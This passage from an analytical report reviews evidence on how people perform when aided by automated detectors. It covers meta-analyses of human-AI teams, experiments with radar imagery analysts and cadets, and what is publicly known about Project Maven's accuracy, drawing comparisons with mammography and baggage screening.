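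Judging coloured dots is much simpler than searching a bag, where people also have to find the target before they can judge it. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley therefore repeated the comparison with simulated baggage screening, and again found that people made poor use of the aid. Neither task reproduces a checkpoint, where bombs are extremely rare and a miss is far worse than a false alarm. But the professional screeners who ignored half of the correct alarms on bare explosives made the same kind of error, giving too little weight to a good machine.

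### Do teams beat their better member?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined this question across a much wider range of tasks. The researchers searched 5,126 papers for experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. They reported each difference in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

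On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second result depended heavily on which was better. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One experiment in the review gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. This would help explain the baggage results. Screeners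 knew what a complete bomb looked like and could judge those alarms, but they had little basis for telling correct alarms from false ones when the alarms were for bare explosives.

The experiments' results varied widely, and the participants included doctors, students and people recruited online, so the average is a poor guide to any one experiment. The comparison with the better member is also slightly biased against teams. Researchers identify the better member by its measured score, and when the person and the machine are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck. This bias should be small where one is much better than the other, which is where the review found the largest losses.

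In over 95% of the systems in the review, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, as in the experiments with coloured dots. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did better. Those teams slightly outperformed the better of the two working alone (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, too wide to draw a conclusion. Automated decision at a checkpoint resembles this division, since the detector decides which bags need a search for explosives and the screener looks for everything else.

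*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes what the negative average means. It re-analyses the experiments in the review and argues that most gave people little chance to learn from the outcomes of their decisions, and so to find out when the AI was right. It also points out that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements often beat both. Learning may well help, but Bartlett and McCarley's participants were told after every image whether they had been right and still fell far short. However, they had the aid for only 150 images, which a screener sees in about half an hour, so screeners at work get more practice, though less feedback.

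In October 2026, Vaccaro's group published *AutoAnalysis*, an automated meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear. It covers more recent research, with similar results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is more negative than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap. It comes from only 171 comparisons, whereas the first comes from 1,955. Most researchers still measure whether people do better with the machine than alone, without checking whether the two together do better than the machine alone.

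## What has been measured with military imagery analysts and automated detection?

Researchers have tested working imagery analysts without a detector, and cadets and the public with simulated detectors, but they have published very little about analysts working with a detector. The closest experiment, from a US Air Force laboratory in 1997, found that automatic cues made people more confident but no more accurate. Officials and journalists describing Project Maven have mostly discussed speed. The few accuracy figures they give are for the algorithm or the soldiers separately, so they don't show how well the two perform together.

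### Analysts without a machine

Some military and intelligence analysts read images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. The images look much like photographs but take long training to interpret. In *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues compared three groups of eight people: working SAR analysts at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre; people who used SAR images regularly but did not search them for a living, mostly radar engineers; and novices.

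Everyone judged 20 pairs of images, with up to 45 seconds for each pair. One image in each pair showed the scene, and the other showed what had changed since an earlier radar image. Half the pairs contained a target of the kind the analysts looked for in their daily work.

| | Analysts | Experienced non-analysts | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.4% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
| Mean time to answer | 9.5 s | 14.5 s | 22.4 s |
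| Time until first look at the target | 2.1 s | 3.0 s | 5.3 s |
| Share of looks that fell on or near the target | 38.9% | 25.3% | 17.4% |

The analysts were clearly faster than the engineers, but the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, since each group made only 160 decisions. Guessing would have scored 50%. If the analysts were equally accurate whether or not a target was present, their 74% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, low enough that a good detector could help them considerably.

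Ewing, Redding and Kettler (2007), in *Human target detection performance using synthetic-aperture radar imagery in a quasi-operational context*, measured ROC curves for image analysts in an experiment that resembled operational work as closely as they could make it. They also quantified the effects of target contrast and background clutter. Planners need curves like these to estimate how much a detector could add.

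### Does search skill carry over to other images?

Matzen's group also tested its participants on tasks unrelated to radar. In one, they looked for a perfect T among similar shapes with an off-centre crossbar. The analysts and novices were about equally accurate (83.0% and 83.3%), but the analysts were faster, taking 3.5 seconds compared with 4.7. The analysts were also faster at finding a Q among Os. They did no better than the novices at mentally rotating objects or remembering positions.

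The analysts were on average ten years older than the novices, so youth cannot explain their speed. But people who search quickly may be more likely to become analysts, and the study could not separate this effect from the effect of the job itself. Matzen and colleagues contrast their result with a 2013 study by Biggs and Mitroff, in which airport screeners were more accurate than novices at a general search task but slower. Professional searchers may therefore carry habits of pace and thoroughness from their work into other search tasks, and these habits differ between jobs.

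Neither result shows that someone trained on one kind of imagery can recognise targets in another. To test that, researchers would have to give radar analysts drone video, for example, and compare them with novices and with analysts already familiar with drone video. In *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues compared people's gaze with maps of the features that stand out in a radar image. They found striking differences between professional analysts and novices, which suggests that much of the skill is knowing where to look in that kind of image.

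### Cues on radar images

After the 1991 Gulf War, there was no evidence that American forces had destroyed any Iraqi mobile Scud launchers. The US Air Force began developing software to mark likely launchers on radar images for aircrew. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports a test of such a system on real images from flights over a Florida air base.

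Every image contained a Soviet-made launcher, a truck chosen because it was easy to confuse with the launcher, and a communications van. The vehicles stood on open ground, beside a line of trees or among scattered pines. Twelve observers looked at 180 images twice, once with four cue boxes on each image and once without. They pointed out the launcher each time and rated their confidence. The study's summary does not describe the observers as analysts.

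On average, the boxes raised the observers' confidence but did not change their accuracy, d′ or speed. Results varied between images, however. When all four boxes were false alarms, observers did worse than without any boxes. They did best when most of the boxes were on vehicles. Trees and scrub made the launcher harder to find, and See's group thought a reliable cueing system might help most in such places.

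An older experiment suggests why the average gain was zero. See and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Jauer and others in which operators picked out the correct target 67% of the time, both without cues and with an automatic screener that made three false alarms per image. They scored 90% when the screener made one false alarm per image and 93% when it made none, though the difference between those two scores could be due to chance. Jauer's group advised designers to aim for no more than one false alarm per image. In the 1997 experiment, at least three of the four boxes would normally have been off the launcher, so the system normally made at least as many false alarms per image as the screener that gave no benefit in the 1986 study.

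The 1997 study is the best public evidence on people using a working detector with overhead imagery, but every image contained a launcher, and the observers knew what they were looking for. The experiment therefore could not measure how often cues would lead an analyst to report a launcher on empty ground. This is a serious gap because most images in a real search would show empty ground.

### Operators' opinions

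In *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration*, Riegler, Stewart and colleagues (1998) asked four operators for their opinions of target recognition software after demonstration flights on JSTARS, an American radar surveillance aircraft. All four said the software's marks helped them. They rated the cue boxes' effect on their situational awareness at 4.75 on average, on a scale where 3 meant no effect and 5 a strongly positive one. Three of the four wanted the system built into their main display.

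Riegler and colleagues did not measure whether the operators found more launchers. The observers in See's experiment also felt more confident with cues, but they were no more accurate. So favourable ratings are weak evidence of better detection.

Ratings may still show what people will tolerate. See's group cites a 1991 study in which observers rated the tactical value of 16 simulated detectors for infrared images. Only two detectors scored above 50 out of 100. Both found at least 70% of targets and made no more than one false alarm per display, which is close to the limit that Jauer's group recommended based on performance.

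### Planted errors

The Sandia researchers later ran five online experiments on what happens when a detector is wrong, and analysed the results of 1,435 members of the public (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024, *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*). Participants searched for a perfect T, much as the radar analysts had done. In four of the experiments, a mock detector put a blue box around the letter it had supposedly identified as a T.

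The first group had no detector and was right 80% of the time. The table shows the results of the second experiment and the score people would have got by answering "present" whenever there was a box. That score is higher than the detector's accuracy because "present" is still correct when the box is on the wrong letter but there is a T elsewhere.

| Detector's outputs that were correct | Score from copying the detector | People's actual score |
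|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% |
| 70% | 80% | 91% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

People using the worst detector scored 20 percentage points higher than the detector did alone, and people using the best detector scored no higher than it did. Matzen's group concluded that even poor detectors help, but the comparison with the unaided group overstates how much, because participants in the second experiment had a qualification for reliable online work and those in the first did not need one. In the later experiments, which also did not require the qualification, people using a detector with 70% correct outputs scored between 80% and 91%, depending on the kinds of error and the instructions.

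The harm from missed targets is clearer. People without a detector found about 74% of the Ts. In the second experiment, people using a detector that was right 90% of the time found only 52% of the Ts it missed, even though they were probably better workers. In the third experiment, when missed targets were the detector's only errors, the figure fell to 37%. People were better at rejecting false boxes, which they could do by checking a single letter.

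When the researchers told participants that it was most important to judge the images without a T correctly, they searched unmarked images for longer and found more of the targets the detector had missed. With the detector that was right 70% of the time, they found 51% of these targets, compared with 28% for people told to judge all images accurately. Telling people to watch for the detector's misses made no clear difference. The first instruction gave people a reason to search every unmarked image, whereas the warning only reminded them that the detector could fail.

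These experiments used letters, but another Sandia study used photographs and included experts. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues asked a few nuclear specialists and a larger group of online novices to look for cooling towers. A simulated detector was right 80% of the time. Correct outputs helped both groups. Wrong outputs made the novices, but not the specialists, less accurate than they were without help. The specialist group was small and the photographs were not overhead images, so this is only weak evidence that knowing the target well protects people from a detector's errors.

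Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting detectors to make more false alarms and fewer misses, because people catch false alarms more easily. That conflicts with the advice from Jauer's group to allow at most one false alarm per image. Each recommendation could be right for the images its group studied. Anyone can check a letter at a glance, and specialists could easily judge whether a marked tower was a cooling tower, though novices found this harder. But in the air force images, the launcher was at most about 11 pixels long and the truck about seven. An analyst might take much longer to dismiss a box around the truck, or might be unable to.

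### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

In the largest experiment with a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. The task did not involve searching. Participants had to judge by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

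In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time. They changed it more often when the images were harder or the adviser was described as extensively tested, and less often if they had done well during practice.

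Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how much participants already knew about AI. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

The design limits what these results can show about automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right, with as many wrong conditions as right ones. In a choice between two answers, advice that is right half the time carries no information, so participants would have done best to ignore it. They could not know this, because the adviser was described to them as trained for the task. Their switching therefore shows how far they trusted the description, but not whether they would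 make good use of a good detector.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that a public sample was suitable because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The practice rounds cast doubt on this. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. People who can barely do a task have less reason than a trained analyst to stick to their own answer.

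Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the public sample got 52%. When the AI gave wrong advice about the easier images, cadets changed their answer to match it in about 8% of cases and the public sample in 18%, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public sample switched at nearly the same rate for both.

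Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure seems to include trials in which people had already given the right answer. The advice was correct in only about half the trials, so 45% of all trials is about 90% of the trials with correct advice. Cadets who were right 77% of the time in practice cannot have disagreed with correct advice that often. The result is therefore poor evidence that cadets distrust algorithms.

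The difference between the cadets and the public in following wrong advice is more credible, but its cause is uncertain. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI familiar to far more people. The cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The test also didn't measure how people handle targets that a machine fails to mark, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice.

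Samples of the general public are useful for comparing instructions or ways of presenting advice, since researchers can recruit thousands of people. But the cadets' results suggest that these samples are a poor guide to how often trained personnel will follow a machine's wrong advice.

### What is public about Maven's accuracy

The early figures for Maven measure the detector's accuracy. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says that a week after combat trials began, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. According to a 2024 Bloomberg report summarised by Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60%, or 30% in snow. The earlier and later Maven figures cover different objects and probably different images, so they do not show that Maven got worse.

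None of these figures comes with a false alarm rate, so nobody can calculate d′ from them. They are also of almost no use for predicting how well soldiers would perform when working with Maven. Soldiers who copied the algorithm would have identified 60% of the tanks, while soldiers who kept all their own correct answers and added all of Maven's would have identified about 94%, assuming the two made independent errors.

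Newer models probably perform better than the 2024 figures show. NGA claims that they match or exceed human performance, but it gives no figures, and the claim covers only the detector, not analysts using it. The experiments with coloured dots and baggage images showed that people can do worse with a good machine than the machine would do by itself.

Reports of military exercises focus more on speed. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that in the first of the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, later that year, the algorithm had to identify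 an inflatable tank standing in the open. Finding one exposed tank shows that the chain from image to weapon works, but it is much easier than finding hidden vehicles among many harmless ones.

Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), say that 20 people using the Maven Smart System performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The system also combines data from many sources and passes it between units, so automated detection can account for only part of the reduction in staff. The comparison is also with methods two decades older. It covers how much work a small staff can do and doesn't measure what share of the targets were correct.

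The war with Iran in 2026 tested Maven on a much larger scale, but the public reports again concern speed and volume. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from March 2026 that US Central Command used the system extensively, and that commanders received information for decisions in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. A faster process could improve accuracy by leaving more time to check difficult cases, or reduce it by giving people more cases to approve, and it is impossible to tell which happened from the number of targets attacked.

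### The missing comparison

The table grades the experiments by who took part, what they looked at and what kind of detector they had.

| Study | People | Images | Detector | Scored against known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matzen and colleagues, radar search | 8 working analysts, 16 others | Real radar images | None | Yes |
| Ewing and colleagues | Image analysts | Radar images | None | Yes |
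| See and colleagues | 12 observers | Real radar images | Working | Yes |
| Riegler and colleagues | 4 aircraft operators | Real radar images, in flight | Working | No, opinions only |
| Gastelum and colleagues | A few nuclear specialists, online public | Photographs of towers | Simulated | Yes |
| Matzen and colleagues, letter search | Online public | Letters | Simulated | Yes |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Public in nine countries | Pictures of aircraft | Simulated advice | Yes |
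| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Pictures of aircraft | Simulated advice | Yes |

No study in the table combines working analysts, overhead images, an automated detector and known answers. There also appears to be no published field comparison of analysts with and without automated detection. Armed forces may hold classified results of this kind, and a lesser-known laboratory report may contain some. But the public record has nothing like the mammography studies, which linked hundreds of thousands of readings to later diagnoses.

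Besides secrecy, another obstacle is that in a war it is often impossible to establish what an analyst missed. Exercises avoid that problem because the organisers know where they placed the targets. The organisers could have some analysts search with the detector and others without it, include plenty of images with no target, and count false alarms as well as hits. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* describes an experiment that compared searches with and without a detector, in which 28 soldiers looked for simulated people in a virtual environment.

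## Which civilian findings carry over to imagery analysts?

Nobody has published a field comparison of imagery analysts working with and without automated detection, so the mammography and baggage studies are the best guide to how it affects their work. But those studies' results depended on conditions such as how easily people could check an alarm and what happened if they were wrong. Imagery analysis shares only some of these conditions, so some findings are much safer to apply than others.

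### Do people make the same mistakes in every job?

The best reason to apply civilian results to imagery analysts is that people have made the same mistakes in very different jobs. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research from fields including aviation, medicine and process control. They found complacency, in which people check a machine less than they should, among both novices and experts, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and it occurred in teams as well as individuals.

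Parasuraman and Manzey traced both problems largely to attention. Complacency appeared when people had other tasks to do at the same time, as an analyst does when watching live video while reporting to a commander. The 2024 review by Vaccaro's group covered a wide range of tasks and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

Later experiments suggest that Parasuraman and Manzey were too pessimistic in concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Forceful warnings reduced misses in Kunar and Watson's experiments, and Sandia's online volunteers found nearly twice as many unmarked letters when their instructions stressed the images without a target. But the bias did not disappear, which still supports the view that it is general.

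The best reason to doubt that civilian findings carry over is that skills and incentives are specific to a job. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that intelligence analysts were initially no better than the general public at telling AI-generated images from real photographs. They improved after a short course, mainly because they called fewer real photographs fake. If analysts' experience does not help them with a task so close to their own work, we should be careful about using radiologists' results to predict how analysts will perform.

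Incentives determine how much evidence a person should demand. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, a person should report a target when its probability is higher than

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Radiologists' and baggage screeners' readiness to say yes is a poor guide to how analysts should or will behave when choosing targets. Their positive calls normally lead to another test or a bag search, so their work is more like watching for signs of an attack. If missing an attack would be 99 times as bad as asking a colleague to check an empty field, an analyst should report a possible sign when the chance that it is real is above 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. If the same analyst is choosing targets for a strike, and hitting a farm lorry would be nine times as bad as letting a missile launcher escape, the chance that the object is a launcher should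 be above 90% before the analyst says yes.

Another objection is that the machine's errors may matter more than the person's. Radiologists presumably had much the same biases in 2021 as in 2007. Yet CAD hardly changed the number of cancers found, while readers in the MASAI trial found 29% more with AI. In the miscue experiment by Huegli and colleagues, only 48 of the detector's 80 alarms were correct, and screeners were good at telling the correct alarms from the false ones. The researchers took this as evidence against complacency, since people can't become complacent about a machine that is wrong so often.

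Parasuraman and Manzey's review is a good reason to expect analysts to make the same kinds of mistake as radiologists and screeners. But how often they err will depend on the detector, the targets and the consequences of a mistake, so it would be unwise to apply the civilian percentages directly.

### Alarms that are nearly always false

Baggage screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, and the radiologists in Nishikawa's study ignored 71% of the correct marks on cancers they had missed. This seems to have happened because most alarms in everyday work were false, and because a closer look at the image often did not settle whether an alarm was correct.

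False alarms will usually outnumber correct ones in imagery analysis too, because targets are rare and search areas are large. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, used a neural network to search 88,643 square kilometres of satellite imagery of south-eastern China. The imagery was divided into 65,666 tiles, each 1.28 kilometres across, and the area contained 16 known missile sites, or about one for every 4,100 tiles. Cancer is more than ten times as common in mammograms as missile sites were in these tiles. After filtering, the software listed 2,079 candidate locations, of which 15 were missile sites, for a PPV of 0.7%.

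Detectors that do very well on test sets can produce many more false alarms than this. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres, because it has to judge millions of small, overlapping squares. They warn that so many errors would tire analysts and put them off using the software. Their own network reduced the list for the same part of China to 354 candidates, including all 16 missile sites, which raised the PPV to 4.5%.

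Smaller targets such as vehicles are probably harder for software to detect. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, says that Maven was making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its introduction in Ukraine. The 2017 missile-site software made one per 43 square kilometres. Lawfare, reviewing the same book, reports that special operators disconnected an early version of Maven because they found it useless, and that more than half of its detections were wrong. Clinics kept using CAD even though its marks were wrong far more often, so the operators may also have had other reasons for disconnecting Maven.

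### An example with 100,000 tiles

A calculation shows what civilian false alarm rates would mean for a large search. All the inputs are assumptions, and none comes from a military system in use:

- An agency processes 100,000 tiles a day, and 25 of them contain a target. This is close to the rate in the missile-site search.
- The detector finds 80% of the targets, whatever its false alarm rate.
- The mammography-like false alarm rate is 6%, about that of Google's system when it read British mammograms alone.
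- The baggage-like rate is 20%, the top of the range that Huegli and colleagues give for current explosives detectors.
- A specialised detector, similar to the one built by Cannaday's group, has a rate of 0.5%.
- An analyst takes ten seconds to judge an alarm, about as long as Sandia's radar analysts took over a pair of images.

| | Mammography-like (6%) | Baggage-like (20%) | Specialised (0.5%) |
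|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms | 5,999 | 19,995 | 500 |
| PPV | 0.33% | 0.10% | 3.8% |
| Time to review all alarms | 17 hours | 56 hours | 1.4 hours |

People who searched for the missile sites without software spent about 3.1 seconds per tile. At that rate, 100,000 tiles would take 87 hours. The baggage-like detector would save only about a third of that time and would miss five of the 25 targets. A 20% false alarm rate is less of a problem at an airport, because screeners have to check every bag anyway.

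The volume of real detections may be much larger. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) reports that the agency's director spoke of sifting through millions of detections a day. Reviewing one million at ten seconds each would take about 350 analysts a full eight-hour shift, so analysts probably never look at most of them.

If analysts ignored half of the correct alarms, as screeners did with bare explosives, they would find only ten of the 25 targets. But the people who reviewed the missile-site candidates ignored few correct alarms. Four novices, three of them students, accepted 92% of the real sites they were shown and only three of more than 8,000 false candidates. Two more experienced people made no mistakes on the candidates they saw, though one was a co-author who had prepared the training material.

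A very low PPV therefore does not always lead people to ignore correct alarms. A missile site is often more than 200 metres across, with launch pads arranged in a ring, and the novices needed only about 1.2 seconds per candidate. They had nothing else to do, and the task took less than an hour. By contrast, the launcher in the 1997 US Air Force experiment was at most about 11 pixels long and looked much like a truck. Analysts are more likely to ignore correct alarms on targets like that, where looking again does not help.

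Other intelligence can help settle a doubtful alarm. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes how Maven combines images with radar, infrared and mobile phone locations. With the mammography-like detector, the odds that an alarm is correct are 1 to 300. If a second source gives a signal that is 100 times as likely from a real target as from an empty field, the odds become 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. The calculation holds only if the two sources' errors are independent. Somebody also has to judge what the combined evidence means, and ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* notes that algorithms are limited in interpreting context the way analysts do.

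### Targets the machine does not mark

People using a detector tend to miss more of the targets it has not marked, even when they have the whole image in front of them. In a large imagery search, analysts may never see the unmarked areas at all.

In the missile-site study, the network detected one of the 16 sites with 99.999% confidence, but in only one small square. The software then discarded isolated detections as noise, which removed the site from the list. All six people who worked from the list missed it, while all three who searched the whole area without software found it. A radiologist would have had a chance to correct such an error, because even in MASAI one reader looked at every low-risk mammogram.

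It can be reasonable to skip the unmarked areas. In the example with the mammography-like detector, reviewing the alarms takes about 50 minutes for each target found. Searching the other 94,000 tiles would take 82 hours and find at most five more targets, or one every 16 hours. An analyst with a deadline will look at the alarms instead. Time pressure is likely to grow, since an NGA official quoted by ISS Tracker wants AI to get information to analysts in minutes rather than hours.

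Detectors also leave targets unmarked because nobody trained them to find those targets. Marcum and colleagues collected 2,570 missile sites from around the world but had to leave out 361 that were too big for the network's window. They also excluded about 5% of the land in their study area because the images were too coarse. Their search had these limits even though it was for a single, well-defined kind of object. According to Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), NGA wants Maven to find "anomalies" as well as known objects. Nobody can list every anomaly in advance, so it will be hard to tell how many such a system misses.

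Moving a detection system to a new place can cause more misses. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* says that Maven's training images came disproportionately from deserts and that it was less successful elsewhere. The Wire China reports that its use has since spread from desert wars to the South China Sea. Marcum's group trained one network on fewer than 100 missile sites in China and another on more than 20 times as many sites worldwide. The first was more accurate at recognising Chinese sites (98.2%) than the second was at recognising sites in general (96.8%). The problem is milder in mammography. Researchers had to reset the thresholds of Google's system when they connected it to British screening sites, but breasts differ much less between hospitals than terrain does between theatres of war.

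Opponents can also deliberately make targets harder to detect. Baggage screening is a better comparison than mammography here, because people hide bombs on purpose and tumours do not hide themselves. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* (Takele, Velayudhan and colleagues, 2026) describes bombs built into phones and laptops, and bombs taken apart so that each piece looks harmless. Some explosives resemble food on an X-ray, and dynamite can look like a bar of marzipan. In the military case, Marcum and colleagues note that crews move missiles between sites and sometimes store them in nearby buildings.

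If an opponent learns what a detector misses, the share of unmarked targets will rise, and so will the harm from people's reliance on it. With the changes in sensitivity from Taplin's mammography study, the net loss is about 1.1 points when the machine marks 80% of targets. If camouflage reduces that to 50%, the loss is about 3.5 points, even if people respond to the machine as before. This counts only the harm from people searching less well, not the further loss of targets that the machine would have helped them find.

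### Boxes on the wrong object

The share of knives that screeners found was about eight percentage points lower when some of the detector's false alarms were on bags that contained a knife. Screeners were less likely to accept these miscues than ordinary false alarms, so they recognised many of them. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may lead people to stop searching too early.

This effect requires an image with more than one kind of target, a machine that marks only some, and a person responsible for finding them all. That describes an analyst looking for anything unusual at an air base, but not one looking for a single type of launcher. False boxes may still make that narrower search worse. In the 1997 experiment, observers looking for a single launcher did worse with four false boxes on the image than with no boxes.

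Miscues could be far more common in imagery than at airports, where perhaps 7% of bags with knives would have one. At ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, a tile of the size used in the missile-site search would average 16, so nearly every real target would have a wrong box somewhere near it. But people may learn to ignore boxes that appear everywhere, and each one would then distract them less. No published experiment has tested this with overhead images.

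The most serious form of this error would be overlooking civilians. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes a map on which yellow outlines show potential targets and blue outlines show friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other places that must not be struck. A yellow outline around a vehicle might draw an analyst's attention away from people standing nearby, and a building without a blue outline might seem safe to hit. The findings from mammography and baggage screening make both errors plausible, but there is no public evidence on how often they happen.

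### Which targets and which analysts benefit

Explosives detectors helped baggage screeners mainly with bare explosives, which are hard to recognise, whereas CAD in mammography helped least with the cancers that radiologists were likely to overlook. This is probably because an explosives detector responds to the material itself, while CAD relied on the same visible signs as the radiologist.

Military systems could resemble either of these. Radar and infrared can show things that an ordinary photograph can't, but a network trained on photographs labelled by analysts may have trouble with the same targets they do. Lawfare reports that during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Software can therefore find hard targets, but people remember and retell such successes, and nobody has published a count of the cases in which analysts saw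 something that Maven missed. Maven has also had trouble in snow, where its reported success with tanks fell by half.

Decoys can fool the person and the machine in the same way. In an exercise that Army Times described, the algorithm succeeded by finding an inflatable tank. In a war, the same detection could be a false alarm, because armies use inflatable tanks as decoys. An analyst who checks the same image may well agree with the software, and the two would then gain less from working together than the formula for an ideal team predicts.

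There is better evidence that less experienced people benefit most. In baggage experiments, students and newer screeners gained more from a machine's help than experienced screeners did. In the missile-site study, novices using the software found 86% of the sites in an average of 42 minutes. Three people with about 700 hours of satellite imagery experience searched the same area without the software and found 85% in an average of 57 hours.

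However, the study had no novices working without software, so we don't know how much the software improved their accuracy. The novices' results also varied, from 11 to 15 sites, while both more experienced people found 15. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that Maven has 20,000 active users, many of whom are probably not trained imagery analysts. These untrained users may benefit most from the software but may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

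### Dividing the work when it is hard to check

Automated decisions at airports and the sorting that reduced the number of readings in MASAI both depend on finding out, within minutes or later, whether the machine was right.

Sorting saves time in imagery too. The missile-site software cut the area people had to examine to 0.15% of the original and made the search 81 times as fast. The saving is far bigger than in mammography because no one has to look at the rest of the area. Agencies can also divide the work by subject. Lopez reports that NGA's director of analysis wanted AI to free people from watching familiar sites to study unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places. That would give people the open-ended work at which detectors are weakest, but it would also leave familiar sites with less human attention, which an opponent might notice.

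It is much harder to establish whether sorting also finds more targets, as it seems to have done in MASAI. Cancer registries showed which cancers Swedish readers had missed, but Marcum's group had no such source. The group started with 14 known sites, added two that all three unaided searchers had found, and was confident of the total because different people kept finding the same sites. Any site that everyone overlooked is missing from the count, so the true hit rates may be lower.

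Checking a random sample of the unmarked tiles would not help much. In the example, five missed targets lie among about 94,000 tiles, so a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of containing one. On average, an agency would have to search nearly 19,000 tiles for each missed target. The person checking would also have to recognise a target that was missed the first time and might be camouflaged.

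Strike results are an even poorer check. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before Maven's introduction in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after, using records from Airwars, which tracks civilian harm. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 deaths per strike. But President Trump had changed the rules for strikes in part of the country shortly before Maven's introduction, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi therefore considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role.

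This is a before-and-after comparison, like the 2007 CAD study, but it covers one country and has no comparison group like the 36 clinics that never adopted the software. It also doesn't measure how many targets analysts missed. The figures cannot establish that Maven caused the increase, or support the claim that it made strikes more accurate. Jon Bateman, introducing a 2026 Carnegie Endowment interview with Manson, said the government would not tell the public whether such systems work.

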